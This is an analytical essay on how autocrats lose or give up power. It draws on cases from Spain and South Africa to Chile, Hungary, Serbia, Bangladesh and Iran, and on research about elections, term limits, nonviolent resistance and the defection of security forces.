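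In November 1976 Suárez persuaded Franco's parliament, which was partly appointed and partly elected, to replace itself with a freely elected one. The measure passed by 425 votes to 59. He legalized the Communist Party the following spring, and its leaders accepted the monarchy. Franco's former officials feared trials and revenge for the civil war of the 1930s, while the opposition feared that the army would step in. An amnesty in 1977 freed political prisoners and protected the old regime's officials from prosecution.

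The old elite kept much of what it had. The king stayed on the throne, and most officers, judges and policemen stayed in their jobs. Suárez won the first two elections. In 1976, former ministers of Franco's founded a party that later became the People's Party, which won national office in 1996.

Treisman counts Spain as democratization by mistake because Franco chose an heir who democratized, but he agrees that the heir did so deliberately, through a pact. The mistake was Franco's, and he died before the transition, which the king, Suárez and the 425 members of parliament who voted for reform then chose to carry out. Strikes and demonstrations had put them under pressure, so their choice was partly a concession, but nobody was about to remove them. Their vote is one of the hardest facts to reconcile with the claim that no ruling group ever gives way unless somebody forces it out.

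**South Africa, 1990–94.** President F. W. de Klerk legalized the African National Congress (ANC) in February 1990 and released its leader, Nelson Mandela, after 27 years in prison. De Klerk's National Party had governed under apartheid, which denied the black majority the vote. The party's supporters feared a revolution and losing their property and jobs under majority rule. ANC leaders feared a civil war and knew that white officers and civil servants could sabotage a new government.

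The resulting agreement protected the white minority in several ways. Albertus and Menaldo, in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), list its main terms:

- The National Party would share power for the first five years, in a cabinet that was meant to decide by consensus.
- Provinces could adopt their own constitutions, and white residents received a veto in local government over policies that affected them.
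- A "sunset clause" protected soldiers, policemen and civil servants, most of them white, from replacement by the new government.

The ANC won the 1994 election with about 63% of the vote, and the National Party came second with about 20%. It left the government in 1996 and dissolved itself in 2005. Its voters fared much better than the party. Albertus and Menaldo report that white South Africans still earned about six times as much as black South Africans on average, and that the country's Gini coefficient was above 0.63, the third highest in the world. Daily Maverick, a South African news outlet that draws on their work, links white owners' continued hold on most arable land to the negotiated constitution.

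South Africa is both Treisman's clearest example of rulers who promised redistribution to prevent a revolution and Albertus and Menaldo's first example of a democracy designed to protect the rich. The transition agreement did include redistribution, as Treisman says, but it also included guarantees that made redistribution harder. Persistent inequality counts against Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction that the vote will bring the poor substantial transfers, but it doesn't show that fear of revolution was unimportant to de Klerk.

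Albertus and Menaldo may also blame the guarantees too much. They themselves note that a new black elite has been more concerned with protecting its own wealth than with sharing it. And white voters and officers might have rejected the deal without the guarantees, so the same transition may not have been possible with fewer of them.

In South Africa, de Klerk's National Party gave up political control under threat. It thought that holding on would end worse, and it negotiated while it still had an army. Slater and Wong cite it as an example of a party that waited too long, since it became irrelevant soon after the political opening. The people it represented lost much less of their influence.

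### Guarantees and comebacks

These bargains raise the same commitment problem as a promise of immunity. As Albertus and Menaldo note, Barbara Geddes argued in 1999 that pacts and constitutions explained few transitions, because nobody could enforce them once the old regime had gone. Albertus and Menaldo reply that outgoing rulers can make their protections hard to remove. They can appoint members of the new legislature, choose who sits on the constitutional court, design an electoral system that favors their allies, or require a very large majority for any amendment.

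Constitutions of this kind are common. In *Elite-Initiated Democratization*, Fearon and Francois combine Albertus and Menaldo's data with Geddes and colleagues' list of regimes. They count 77 transitions from autocracy to democracy between 1946 and 2004, and in 37 of them (48%) the new democracy had an autocratic constitution.

The 48% figure suggests that about half of outgoing regimes had some influence over what came next, which makes leaving less of a loss than the word "surrender" implies. It does not show that 48% of the rulers left willingly, because a constitution can protect rulers who conceded or miscalculated as well as those who chose to leave. Chile, for example, kept Augusto Pinochet's constitution even though he had expected to win the plebiscite that ended his rule.

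A ruling party that gives up power can also hope to win it back in elections. *Authoritarian Successor Parties Worldwide* (Loxton 2016) studies parties that grew out of dictatorships and competed under democracy. These include former ruling parties, such as the KMT, and new parties founded by senior figures from the old regime, such as Spain's People's Party. Since the 1970s, prominent parties of this type have emerged in nearly three-quarters of new democracies, and voters have returned them to office in more than half. They have therefore regained office in at least two-thirds of the new democracies where they became prominent.

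Loxton attributes the success of authoritarian successor parties largely to what they inherit, which may include a national organization, loyal voters, or a reputation for competence. Their authoritarian past also loses them votes. These parties can help or harm democracy. A party that expects to win again has a reason to accept defeat, but it may also use its position to defend old privileges.

His figures support Slater and Wong's view that rulers can have a future in a democracy, but they don't show that this prospect persuaded many rulers to leave. Hugo Banzer of Bolivia founded his party after a coup had overthrown him, and former officials in Tunisia founded Nidaa Tounes after the revolution of 2011. Sources disagree about Jerry Rawlings of Ghana, who went from dictator to freely elected president. Democracy Paradox's *The Democratization of Taiwan* (2022) offers him as an example of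 democratizing from strength, but Loxton says he was forced to begin the transition.

### Myanmar's reversal

Myanmar's generals protected themselves more thoroughly than most. Their 2008 constitution reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for serving officers and required more than three-quarters of the votes for important amendments, so civilians could not pass such amendments without the army's consent. The army also appointed the ministers in charge of defense, the police and the borders.

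Myanmar's junta handed power in 2011 to a government led by Thein Sein, a recently retired general. He released political prisoners, relaxed censorship and allowed the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi to enter parliament. Her party, the National League for Democracy, won the 2015 election by a landslide and formed a government. The party could pass laws but, as Fearon and Francois point out, could not carry them out in areas the army controlled. Its main leverage over the army was the threat to leave the government, which would deprive the arrangement of its legitimacy.

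In November 2020 the League won again, taking 396 of the 476 contested seats, while the party allied with the army won 33. The generals alleged fraud, and on February 1, 2021, they arrested Suu Kyi and took back full control.

Slater and Wong count Myanmar among their six cases of concession, though they say its reforms arguably stopped short of democracy. Under Geddes and colleagues' rules, it would still have been an autocracy after the reforms, because the army dictated policy in important areas. On that view, the generals shared some of their power without giving it up. The opening of 2011 was fairly voluntary, since no uprising forced it, but the generals kept the means to end it.

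Besides the rulers' motives, Slater and Wong disagree with Acemoglu and Robinson about how easily rulers can undo reform, as the coup illustrates. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the vote reassures the poor because the elite can't easily take it back. Slater and Wong think strong rulers dare to experiment partly because they can reverse course if the results are bad. Keeping this option makes reform less threatening to an army, but it also gives the army's opponents less reason to trust it.

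Indonesia's army had also dominated politics for decades, but its democracy survived. Slater and Wong attribute the difference largely to Golkar, Suharto's ruling party, which had deep local roots and could compete in fair elections. Golkar joined every coalition government from the 1999 elections to 2012. Myanmar's generals had no comparable party. The comparison can't prove the point, since Indonesia was also richer and its army had given up its reserved seats in parliament by 2004. But it suggests that constitutional vetoes are a poor substitute for a party that can win votes, because rulers who expect to keep losing elections have little reason to keep holding them.

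## Incumbents removed by elections

Many autocrats hold elections without intending to give up power. In *Autocratic Elections* (2017), Knutsen, Nygård and Wig describe several ways in which elections can help a ruler. He learns from the results where his opponents are concentrated and can send money or police there. Seats in a legislature give rivals something to lose. Running a campaign gives the ruling party and the bureaucracy practice working together, and even an unfair election may make the regime look more legitimate at home and abroad.

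Mexico's ruling party, the PRI, won the presidential election of July 1982 with 74.4% of the vote, against 16.4% for the runner-up. It regularly let other parties compete and win some seats in the legislature, and used elections to buy off or deter its opponents.

But elections also make it easier for opponents to act together. People who dislike a dictatorship often can't tell how many others would join a protest, and protesting is safer in a large crowd. An election gives everyone the same date to act. A poor result for the ruler shows that he is weak, and obvious fraud angers people all over the country at once. Army officers may then stage a coup, either because they expect public support or because they want to prevent a revolution.

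In Guatemala, the regime's chosen candidate won the March 1982 election as expected, but allegations of fraud set off protests and violence, and officers seized power before the end of the month. The election may not have caused the coup, since the choice of candidate had possibly divided the army already.

### How dangerous an election is

Knutsen and colleagues tested both effects on 259 autocratic regimes in 115 countries from 1946 to 2008, using Geddes and colleagues' list of regime breakdowns. Only 10% of the years in their data included an election for the country's top office, but 35% of the 199 breakdowns happened in those years. That works out to a breakdown in about 18% of years with such an election, compared with less than 4% of other years.

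Their main model controls for national income, economic growth, natural resources, the size of the army, the age of the regime and how democratic the region is. It allows an election to have one effect that fades quickly and another that fades slowly. The estimated risk of breakdown was five times higher in an election year than five years later. In a more flexible model, the long-term benefit to the regime appeared to outweigh the initial danger after about six years. Both effects appeared only when more than one party could legally compete.

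An example shows why a ruler might accept this trade-off. Suppose a regime without elections has a 4% chance of falling each year, and so an 82% chance of lasting five years. Another regime holds an election that raises its risk to 10% for one year. If its risk is 2% in each of the next four years, its chance of lasting all five is 83%, slightly better than without the election. If its risk is 3% in those years, the chance is 80%, and the ruler would have done better not to hold the election.

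The benefit to the ruler therefore depends on the long-term effect, which is less certain than the short-term one. Dictators may call elections because they are already in trouble, which would make elections look more dangerous than they are. To account for this, Knutsen and colleagues used elections in other autocracies, nearby and worldwide, to predict when a regime would hold its own. A regime that holds an election because its neighbors do is less likely to be reacting to a crisis at home. In this test, the short-term danger still appeared, but the long-term benefit was no longer statistically significant. The method isn't conclusive, because elections elsewhere predict a regime's own elections only moderately well.

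Part of the short-term link also comes from how breakdown is defined, since a regime that loses an election and leaves office counts as having broken down in an election year. Some military rulers had already decided to give up power before they called the vote. When Knutsen and colleagues reclassified breakdowns in which the incumbent did not run, the estimated risk was smaller but still substantial.

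### Chile's plebiscite of 1988

Augusto Pinochet's regime wrote a constitution in 1980 that gave him eight more years as president and then required a plebiscite on a single candidate. The heads of the armed services and the national police chose Pinochet as the candidate. A "yes" vote would give him another eight years, and a "no" vote would lead to a competitive election the following year.

Pinochet had reason to expect a "yes" in the 1988 plebiscite. He had won plebiscites in 1978 and 1980, both held without a proper voter register. By 1988 the economy was growing again, the government dominated television, and the opposition had spent years arguing over whether to take part in a vote under his constitution.

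The 1988 vote was much harder to rig. In 1985 the Constitutional Tribunal, which the regime itself had created, ruled that an independent electoral court must supervise the plebiscite. The state drew up a new register, and more than 90% of eligible adults signed up. The "no" campaign, an alliance of more than a dozen parties, had 15 minutes of free television time each night. It also sent representatives to polling stations across the country to report the results so it could make its own count.

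On the night of October 5, the government published early returns that showed Pinochet ahead, then released little more for hours. The opposition's count showed him losing. Shortly before a late-night meeting at the presidential palace, the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters that the "no" side had won. At the meeting, Pinochet asked the other commanders for emergency powers. According to declassified American intelligence reports, he spoke of using troops to take control of the capital. Matthei and the others refused, and the government conceded. The "no" side won about 56% of valid votes.

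Knutsen and colleagues mention Chile's plebiscite as a vote that may have had no effect of its own, because a negotiated transition came first. But Pinochet campaigned to stay in power, and the main negotiations over changing the constitution took place in 1989, after he had lost. Without the plebiscite, the other commanders would have had no clear occasion to refuse him.

Their refusal also suggests that Pinochet was more constrained than Huntington's description of Chile as a personal dictatorship implies. He had forced out Matthei's predecessor in 1978, but each service still had its own commander, and together the commanders could deny him the support he needed to overturn the result. Nobody used force to remove him, so Chile counts against the strong claim that autocrats leave only when someone forces them out. But it is a poor example of a ruler choosing to give up power, because he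 tried to stay after losing. He also lost less in defeat than many dictators do, since he remained head of the army until 1998.

### Elected leaders who weaken democracy

Many of the leaders who have recently lost power at the polls first came to office in democratic elections. A backsliding leader is an elected leader who weakens their country's democracy, for example by taking control of courts or restricting the press. In *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit*, Corrales and Stokes (2026) identify 27 episodes of backsliding in 22 countries since 1999. In 20 of them, the leader left before the country became a full autocracy, and in 15 of those 20, the successor stopped the damage or began to reverse it.

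Elections and term limits were the most common routes out:

- **Lost elections.** Six leaders lost when they sought another term, in Hungary, Poland, Brazil, the United States, Botswana and Zambia. Turnout rose sharply in all six elections.
- **Term limits.** Six leaders left because of limits on how long a president could serve. They include Vladimir Voronin of Moldova and Andrés Manuel López Obrador of Mexico.
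- **Removal by the party.** The clearest case is South Africa's Jacob Zuma, whom the African National Congress forced to resign in 2018.
- **Protest and impeachment.** These have also removed leaders, but impeachment often fails and can strengthen a president who survives it, as Corrales told the interviewer Selcuk Gultasli, in *Prof. Corrales*.

Only Nicaragua and Venezuela became consolidated autocracies during the period. Corrales and Stokes exclude Russia because it was not democratic enough in the 1990s to count as a democracy in decline.

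These results are encouraging for opponents of such leaders, but removal was often slow. Backsliding leaders spent nine years in office on average, longer than the roughly seven years that Geddes and colleagues found for autocrats. The autocrats' average is low partly because military rulers lose office quickly. Some exits also left the ruling group in power. Corrales and Stokes think López Obrador accepted his term limit partly because he would be succeeded by someone he had chosen from his own party, much as Ávila Camacho was in the 1940s.

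A defeat can also be temporary. *Post-illiberal Transitions* (Enyedi, 2026) lists governments hostile to liberal democracy that have lost elections since 2015. It includes the 2020 defeats of Donald Trump and of Robert Fico's party in Slovakia, and both men later returned to office.

### Hungary in April 2026

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, lost Hungary's April 2026 election after 16 years in government. *A New Day for Democracy* (Diamond, 2026) dates the defeat to May, but Corrales and Stokes wrote in May that it had happened the month before.

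Fidesz had made it much easier for itself to win elections. It redrew the constituencies and changed the voting rules to favor the largest party, so that in 2014 it won two-thirds of the seats with 45% of the party-list vote. In 2018 friendly owners gave more than 400 media outlets to a single pro-government foundation.

The winner, Péter Magyar, was a Fidesz insider until he broke with the party in 2024. His new party, Tisza, won most of the opposition vote, which several parties had split at earlier elections. Corrales (2026) sees a similar pattern in Brazil, Poland and Hungary, where broad coalitions united behind one candidate and corruption was an especially effective issue. Electoral rules that reward the largest party can also hurt the party that wrote them, once a single rival overtakes it.

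Enyedi argues that splits within the ruling elite contributed only slightly to the defeats he studied. Magyar's break with Fidesz is a partial exception, though he did not take much of the party with him.

Orbán had good reasons to accept the result. Hungary belongs to the European Union and receives money from it, so stealing the election could have been very expensive. His party also still had a national organization it could use to compete again.

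Magyar's government inherited a state full of Fidesz appointees. Constitutional Court judges serve for 12 years and the chief prosecutor for nine, so their terms can outlast two or three governments. Fidesz had also transferred most public universities to foundations with its allies on their boards. *Lessons in Democratic Renewal* (Emmons and Warren, 2026) examines six countries where democratic forces have returned to power, including Hungary and Poland, and reports that none has yet recovered its earlier level of democracy.

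### Serbia in October 2026

In Serbia, an election removed a government that had withstood nearly two years of protest. After a railway station canopy in Novi Sad collapsed in November 2024, killing 16 people, students blockaded universities and demanded that officials answer for corruption. More than 350,000 people gathered in Belgrade on March 15, 2025, but the government did not give way.

In May 2025 the students changed course and called for an early election. The government refused and put the election off for almost a year and a half, expecting to be in a stronger position later. The political scientist Dušan Spasojević argues in *Going Against the Odds* (Review of Democracy, 2026) that the students used this time to create "a party without calling it a party" by choosing 250 candidates, writing a program and training election workers.

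Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, finally called the parliamentary election for October 25, 2026. His last permitted term was ending, so he needed another way to stay in power, according to Meduza's *Can Serbia’s student protesters stop Aleksandar Vučić from becoming prime minister?* (2026). He resigned as president in September to run in the election.

International observers said that campaign conditions were seriously unfair, according to Mašina's *Međunarodni posmatrači* (2026). *Šef posmatračke misije OEBS* (2026) reports that the head of their mission said Vučić's Serbian Progressive Party (SNS) had benefited from misuse of state resources and from intimidation of voters, candidates and civic groups. Caldero's *Serbia Vote Was Uneven, Observers Say* (2026) adds that media coverage favored the ruling party.

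The students tried to reach voters who relied on that coverage. They visited more than 400 towns and settlements and organized over 35,000 poll watchers and mobile monitors, according to *Yes, Protest Still Works. Serbia Just Proved It* (Popovic, 2026). Earlier marches had taken them through rural areas that supported the SNS. *How Serbia's Students Defeated a Regime* (Cicvarić, 2026) says the marches began because bus and train services were often canceled before large rallies. Cicvarić belonged to the movement, and Popovic helped lead the protests against an earlier Serbian ruler, Slobodan Milošević, so both may give organizers too much credit.

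Turnout was nearly 70%, the highest since the breakup of Yugoslavia. The Student List won 52.7% of the vote and about 140 of the 250 seats. Early projections gave Vučić's coalition 39.3%, according to Xinhua's *Serbia's Vucic concedes election defeat as student-led movement claims victory* (2026).

Vučić conceded by 9:30 that night, saying his own sample of the results made the defeat clear. Spasojević thinks the margin was too large for the government even to challenge the result. The poll watchers probably mattered too, because they would have made a false count easier to expose. As in Chile, the ruler might have disputed a close or uncertain result, but his opponents could check it themselves.

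The SNS kept about 105 seats. It had controlled nearly every level of government, including most local councils, which a parliamentary election does not replace. But it no longer holds the presidency. Capivote's *Sérvia 2026* (2026) reports that the speaker of parliament, who comes from the Student List, is acting president until an election on December 27. The SNS has decided to boycott that election. Vučić complained of "absolute terror" while considering the boycott, according to Demócrata's *Vucic is considering removing the SNS from Serbia's presidential elections* (2026). An analyst quoted in The New Union Post's *Serbia's Student List prepares to win presidential elections* (2026) thinks the party is close to collapse.

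### Leaders who escape term limits

Vučić resigned to run for parliament partly because a term limit barred him from another term as president, but other presidents have changed the limit. Freedom House's *Overstaying Their Welcome* (2026) finds that in at least 36 countries, the current head of state has altered such rules or benefited from a change to them in order to stay in power. Six presidents cleared the way to stay longer during 2025, five in Africa (Chad, Cameroon, Djibouti, Guinea-Bissau and Côte d'Ivoire) and one in El Salvador.

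When Yoweri Museveni took power in Uganda in 1986, he said Africa's problem was leaders who wanted to stay in power too long. He has since removed the limits on how long he could serve, and he is still president.

More than 85% of the presidents trying to prolong their time in office govern countries that Freedom House rates "Not Free", and the rest govern "Partly Free" countries. This suggests that term limits work best where courts, parties or voters can enforce them, and that they offer weak protection against a ruler who already controls those institutions. The figures don't show how often presidents evade term limits, because they leave out the presidents who obeyed them.

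Trying to remove a term limit can also be risky. Evo Morales of Bolivia lost a 2016 referendum on running again but ran anyway, which led to a crisis that drove him from office. Hugo Chávez of Venezuela lost a 2007 referendum on ending his term limit but won another in 2009, after offering to end term limits for other elected officials as well.

### Whether backsliding leaders count as autocrats

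These cases are evidence about autocrats only if the leaders were autocrats, which researchers dispute. Corrales and Stokes treat Orbán as a leader who was eroding a democracy, and count his defeat as an exit before full autocracy, but V-Dem had classed both Hungary and Serbia as electoral autocracies for several years. Under Geddes and colleagues' rules, whether Orbán was an autocrat depends on whether he limited competition in later elections, and it is debatable whether his advantages in the media and the voting system would meet that test.

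If Orbán and Vučić were autocrats, their defeats are further evidence against the strong claim, because both lost power without a coup, an invasion or an uprising. We can learn little from their defeats about how autocracies end if they were still leading damaged democracies. On either view, both men ran to win and then accepted defeat, so their cases aren't evidence against the weak claim, that autocrats seldom choose to leave.

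Malaysia is a clearer example of an autocracy losing an election. Its ruling coalition had governed since independence in 1957, and it handed over power after losing in 2018.

These defeats are more informative about entrenchment. The SNS lost after fourteen years in office and Malaysia's coalition after six decades, even though both had used their time in power to tilt elections in their favor. Still, their defeats don't show that entrenched rulers are generally easy to vote out. An opposition can win an election only if the ruler still allows a real contest, and the rulers with the firmest control may never take that risk. Corrales and Stokes's figures have a similar limit, because their 20 exits exclude by definition any leader who completed the move to autocracy. The figures show that backsliding leaders can often be removed before that point, which is a good reason for opponents to act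 early, but not how hard it would have been to remove them afterwards.

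## Protest, coups and foreign force

Rulers who never risk a real election can still lose power to crowds, soldiers or foreign troops. *Anti-regime Uprisings and the Emergence of Electoral Authoritarianism* (Kim 2016) reports that popular uprisings caused one in four autocratic collapses in Geddes and colleagues' data, and one in three coerced ones. These cases can't refute the strong claim, but they help show how hard it is to force a ruler out and whether it has become harder.

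### Peaceful and violent campaigns

The best-known comparison of protest with armed revolt is Stephan and Chenoweth's 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works*. It covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a regime, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. A campaign counted as a success if it reached its goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By this test, 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

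Stephan and Chenoweth give two reasons why nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. More people are willing to join a strike or a march than a guerrilla army, and a government that shoots unarmed people is more likely to lose supporters at home and abroad. They estimate that when governments responded with violence, nonviolent campaigns were more than six times as likely as violent ones to succeed fully.

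Much of the criticism concerns how Stephan and Chenoweth chose the campaigns. They took the nonviolent ones from books and articles about protest movements, then asked experts what was missing. Most of the violent ones came from lists of civil wars, and the main list includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths, which are hard to overlook even when the insurgency fails. The nonviolent list probably omits many failures, because a peaceful movement that the police break up in its first week may leave little trace. Stephan and Chenoweth call this the major limitation of their study.

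*Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) reports that the political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq found 13 South American campaigns missing from the list. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that the list had gaps but replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria.

It would take many such omissions to remove the gap in the raw success rates. On the list, 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded. If the true rate were 26%, researchers would have to have missed about 104 failures for every 100 nonviolent campaigns they recorded.

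The result is much more fragile once a statistical model accounts for other differences between campaigns, such as country size. Dworschak reran the eight main models from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan 2011), the book that grew out of the article. In three, the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant. The most complete of the other five covers 134 campaigns. In that model, nonviolent methods multiplied the odds of success by about 2.6, but the margin of error runs from slightly below one to more than seven, where one means no advantage. Adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was usually enough to make that result insignificant too.

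This test may be too harsh, because the model also controls for the number of participants. If nonviolence works mainly by attracting more people, comparing campaigns of equal size hides much of its effect. When Dworschak removed that control, the advantage of nonviolence grew and would hold even if more failed campaigns were missing from the data. Unmeasured differences might still explain it, though. For example, people may be more willing to protest peacefully where the regime is already weak.

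In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) go further, saying that Chenoweth and Stephan misreported some results in ways that favored nonviolence and that the data provide no clear basis for claiming it has a substantial advantage. The book's web page now carries an erratum and corrected tables dated April 2026. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* list includes an August working paper with Stephan, "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong".

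Neither critique finds that violence works better. The safest reading is that nonviolent campaigns have done at least as well as violent ones, though nobody has reliably measured the size of any advantage.

### The 3.5% figure

The same research produced a popular rule of thumb. *The '3.5% rule'* (Robson, 2019) reported that campaigns involving at least 3.5% of a country's population had never failed. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) describes the figure as a summary of past cases that doesn't guarantee future success. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%, and Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had sent forces to support the monarchy.

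Serbia also fits the rule poorly. The Belgrade rally of March 2025 drew about 5% of the population, but the government stayed in office for another 19 months and then lost an election.

A regime's weakness may also partly explain crowd size. People are more willing to join protests when they think the ruler is about to fall, so some of the largest crowds probably gathered because the regime was already failing.

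### Why protest now brings less change

The success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from over 65% in the 1990s to 34% after 2010, according to Chenoweth's figures. Among violent campaigns, 8% have succeeded since 2010, according to Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*. Nonviolent campaigns were therefore about four times as likely to succeed as violent ones in the 2010s, up from twice as likely in the original study.

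Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026), in *Only a Moment in Time?*, tested whether the decline could be due to chance. From a new catalogue of opposition movements since 1789, compiled by Dahl, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) in *Mass Mobilization in the Modern Era*, they selected campaigns that had at least 1,000 participants and demanded democratic reform. They then estimated how much a campaign raised an autocracy's chance of becoming a democracy during the campaign or in the two years after it, and allowed this effect to vary over time between 1900 and 2019.

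Research by Ida Rudolfsen, Marianne Dahl and colleagues found that mass protests had no detectable effect on democratization for most of the twentieth century. A clear effect appeared in the early 1980s, peaked just before 2000, and was no longer statistically significant by about 2014. In allAfrica's *Mass Protests That Led to Regime Change Had Their Heyday* (2026), Rudolfsen and Dahl call these decades a "golden age".

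Before the golden age began in 1980, mass protest made rulers more likely to fall, but democracy rarely followed. In Ethiopia in 1974, strikes and demonstrations helped bring down Emperor Haile Selassie, and a military dictatorship replaced him. Since the golden age ended in about 2010, mass protest has had no clear effect even on whether the ruler falls.

These results don't depend on a few famous cases. The peak would flatten noticeably only if more than 20 of the golden age's successful campaigns had failed. The decline is less certain, because it would weaken substantially if about ten of the failed campaigns after 2010 had succeeded, and because the data end in 2019.

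Dahl and colleagues checked several proposed causes against the same data, and most did not fit.

| Proposed cause | What the data show |
|---|---|
| Protest moved to poorer countries | Autocracies with campaigns were poorer than other autocracies in the 1980s and 1990s, and richer in the 2010s |
| Protest moved to less promising regions | The rise and fall remain when any one region is left out |
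| Movements became smaller | Average size fell during the golden age and rose after 2010 |
| Movements lost coordinated leadership | Coordinated leadership became rarer during the golden age and more common after 2010 |
| Governments became more violent | Average physical repression in countries with campaigns fell from 0.63 in the 1980s to 0.45 in the 2010s, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Governments tightened control of civic groups | Control fell from 0.62 in the 1980s to 0.48 in the 1990s, and was 0.51 in the 2010s |

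The last result is less decisive than the others, because control in the 2010s was slightly tighter than in the 1990s, when protest worked best. Average repression is also a crude measure. A government that arrests 50 key organizers may need less violence than one that fires into a crowd, and so would score as less repressive.

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in how movements organize, while also blaming cleverer governments. As Dahl and colleagues summarize the argument, recent movements have attracted a smaller share of the population and relied too much on street protest and social media. Dahl and colleagues object that social media can't explain why protest also rarely led to democracy before 1980.

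They think changes in world politics are a more promising explanation, though they have not tested it. As the Cold War wound down, the United States worried less about the results of elections in friendly dictatorships, and some lenders made political reform a condition of loans. After 2001, fear of Islamist militants made Western governments value stability more, and China offered autocrats money and diplomatic support without asking for reform. This would explain both the rise and the decline, and it fits Haggard and Kaufman's observation that many dictatorships lost foreign support around 1990.

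If the explanation is right, autocracies both new and old became harder to topple after about 2010, so the fact that a regime survived recent protests is weak evidence that it is entrenched.

### When soldiers and police refuse orders

A ruler facing a large crowd depends on security forces to follow orders. Stephan and Chenoweth found that defection by those forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success. They counted only large-scale failures to carry out orders as defection, not a few individual desertions.

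Campaigns could succeed without defections by the security forces, which occurred in about 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones. In many of the Eastern European revolutions of 1989, civilian officials may have withdrawn their support even though the security forces did not defect. But the 52% figure probably understates how often soldiers decide the outcome, because a ruler who learns that his troops won't shoot may resign without ordering them to.

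According to Kim, soldiers and police may disobey because they think it wrong to shoot unarmed people, fear prosecution abroad, or fear revenge at home if the regime falls. Diamond recalls in *A New Day for Democracy* that civilians in Manila in 1986, including nuns with rosaries, blocked the tanks Marcos had sent to end the protests, so the crews could not advance without driving over them.

Sympathy may be weaker when the protesters belong to a different ethnic group. *Resistance is not futile* (2026) reports that campaigns made up only of excluded groups have succeeded less often than those made up only of privileged groups, though excluded groups have still done better with nonviolent methods than violent methods.

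Stephan and Chenoweth expected peaceful protest to produce more defections than armed revolt, but they found no statistically significant difference. It is also unclear whether defections bring down a regime or soldiers defect because they can see it is finished.

Rulers try to keep their security forces loyal, for example by paying elite units well, recruiting from communities that support them, and creating separate forces that watch one another. Governments have recently become better at this, according to a Peace Science Digest summary of Chenoweth's work. Officers who have already killed protesters may also stay loyal because they have reason to fear whoever takes over.

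### Why uprisings take everyone by surprise

The economist Timur Kuran argues that people living under a dictatorship hide what they think, which he calls preference falsification. Each person has a private opinion of the regime and a threshold that nobody else can see, which is the number of others who must protest before that person will risk joining them.

Suppose a village has ten people. Anna will protest alone. Two of her neighbors will each join once two people are protesting, and the other seven will join one at a time as the number of protesters reaches three, four, and so on up to nine. Anna protests, nobody follows, and the village looks loyal. Now suppose one of the two neighbors becomes slightly angrier and will join just one protester. He joins Anna, which makes two, so the other neighbor joins as well. The remaining seven then follow one at a time until all ten are protesting.

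Only one person's opinion changed slightly, so a survey of the village would have found almost the same discontent before and after, even if everyone had answered honestly. *Now Out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) cites a survey taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them.

Likewise, a soldier who disobeys alone may be court-martialed or shot, but is fairly safe if the whole regiment disobeys.

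Kuran's account is more useful for explaining why predictions failed than for making new ones, because researchers can estimate people's thresholds only after people have acted, and almost any outcome would fit some set of thresholds. But it does give a good reason not to treat the absence of protest as evidence of entrenchment, since a regime that most people secretly hate can look the same from outside as one that most people support.

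### Bangladesh, Madagascar and Iran

Three recent uprisings show how much the outcome depends on the security forces. In July 2024, student protests in Bangladesh over quotas for government jobs grew into a revolt against the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. The UN human rights office estimates that as many as 1,400 people died, most of them shot by the security forces. The killing brought more people onto the streets, and the army's commanders decided that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. Hasina fled to India on August 5.

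An interim government under the economist Muhammad Yunus replaced her. Diamond wrote in October 2026 that the uprising had made a return to dominant-party politics possible, so her fall may not produce a lasting democracy.

In Madagascar, young people began protesting in September 2025 over water and power cuts. On October 11 an elite army unit, CAPSAT, told other soldiers to refuse orders to shoot and joined the crowds. President Andry Rajoelina fled within days, but the protesters did not choose his successor. CAPSAT's colonel, Michael Randrianirina, made himself president and promised elections within two years. The same unit had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009.

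Iran's security forces obeyed the government during the protests that began on December 28, 2025, over the collapse of the currency. Protesters soon demanded the end of the Islamic Republic, and the government cut off the internet on January 8. *بعد ستة أشهر* (Ilves 2026) reports that security forces then killed thousands of protesters in two days. The protests subsided after the killings.

Estimates of the death toll differ more than tenfold. In January, the Iranian government put the total at 3,117, including members of the security forces. The US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency had confirmed about 7,000 deaths by February. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranians testify about regime murders of loved ones in Jan. massacres* cites estimates of 35,000 to 40,000. *Six Months After Iran's January 2026 Protests* (Novak, 2026), published in July on a site hostile to the regime, described the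 toll as still uncertain. Confirmed counts tend to be too low when families are afraid to report deaths, and the highest estimates are hard to check.

Even Iran's official death toll is more than twice the UN's estimate for Bangladesh, but the number of deaths doesn't explain why Bangladesh's government fell and Iran's survived. Bangladesh's army stopped obeying after far fewer killings, while Iran's rulers had the Revolutionary Guards and the Basij militia, which the Islamic Republic created to defend itself. This fits Lachapelle and colleagues' argument that revolutionary regimes build unusually loyal security forces, though one case can't confirm it.

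The United States and Israel then launched a war on Iran on February 28, 2026, as The Conway Daily Sun reports, and killed Ali Khamenei in an airstrike. Within about two months, the Islamic Republic had survived both a mass uprising and the death of its leader.

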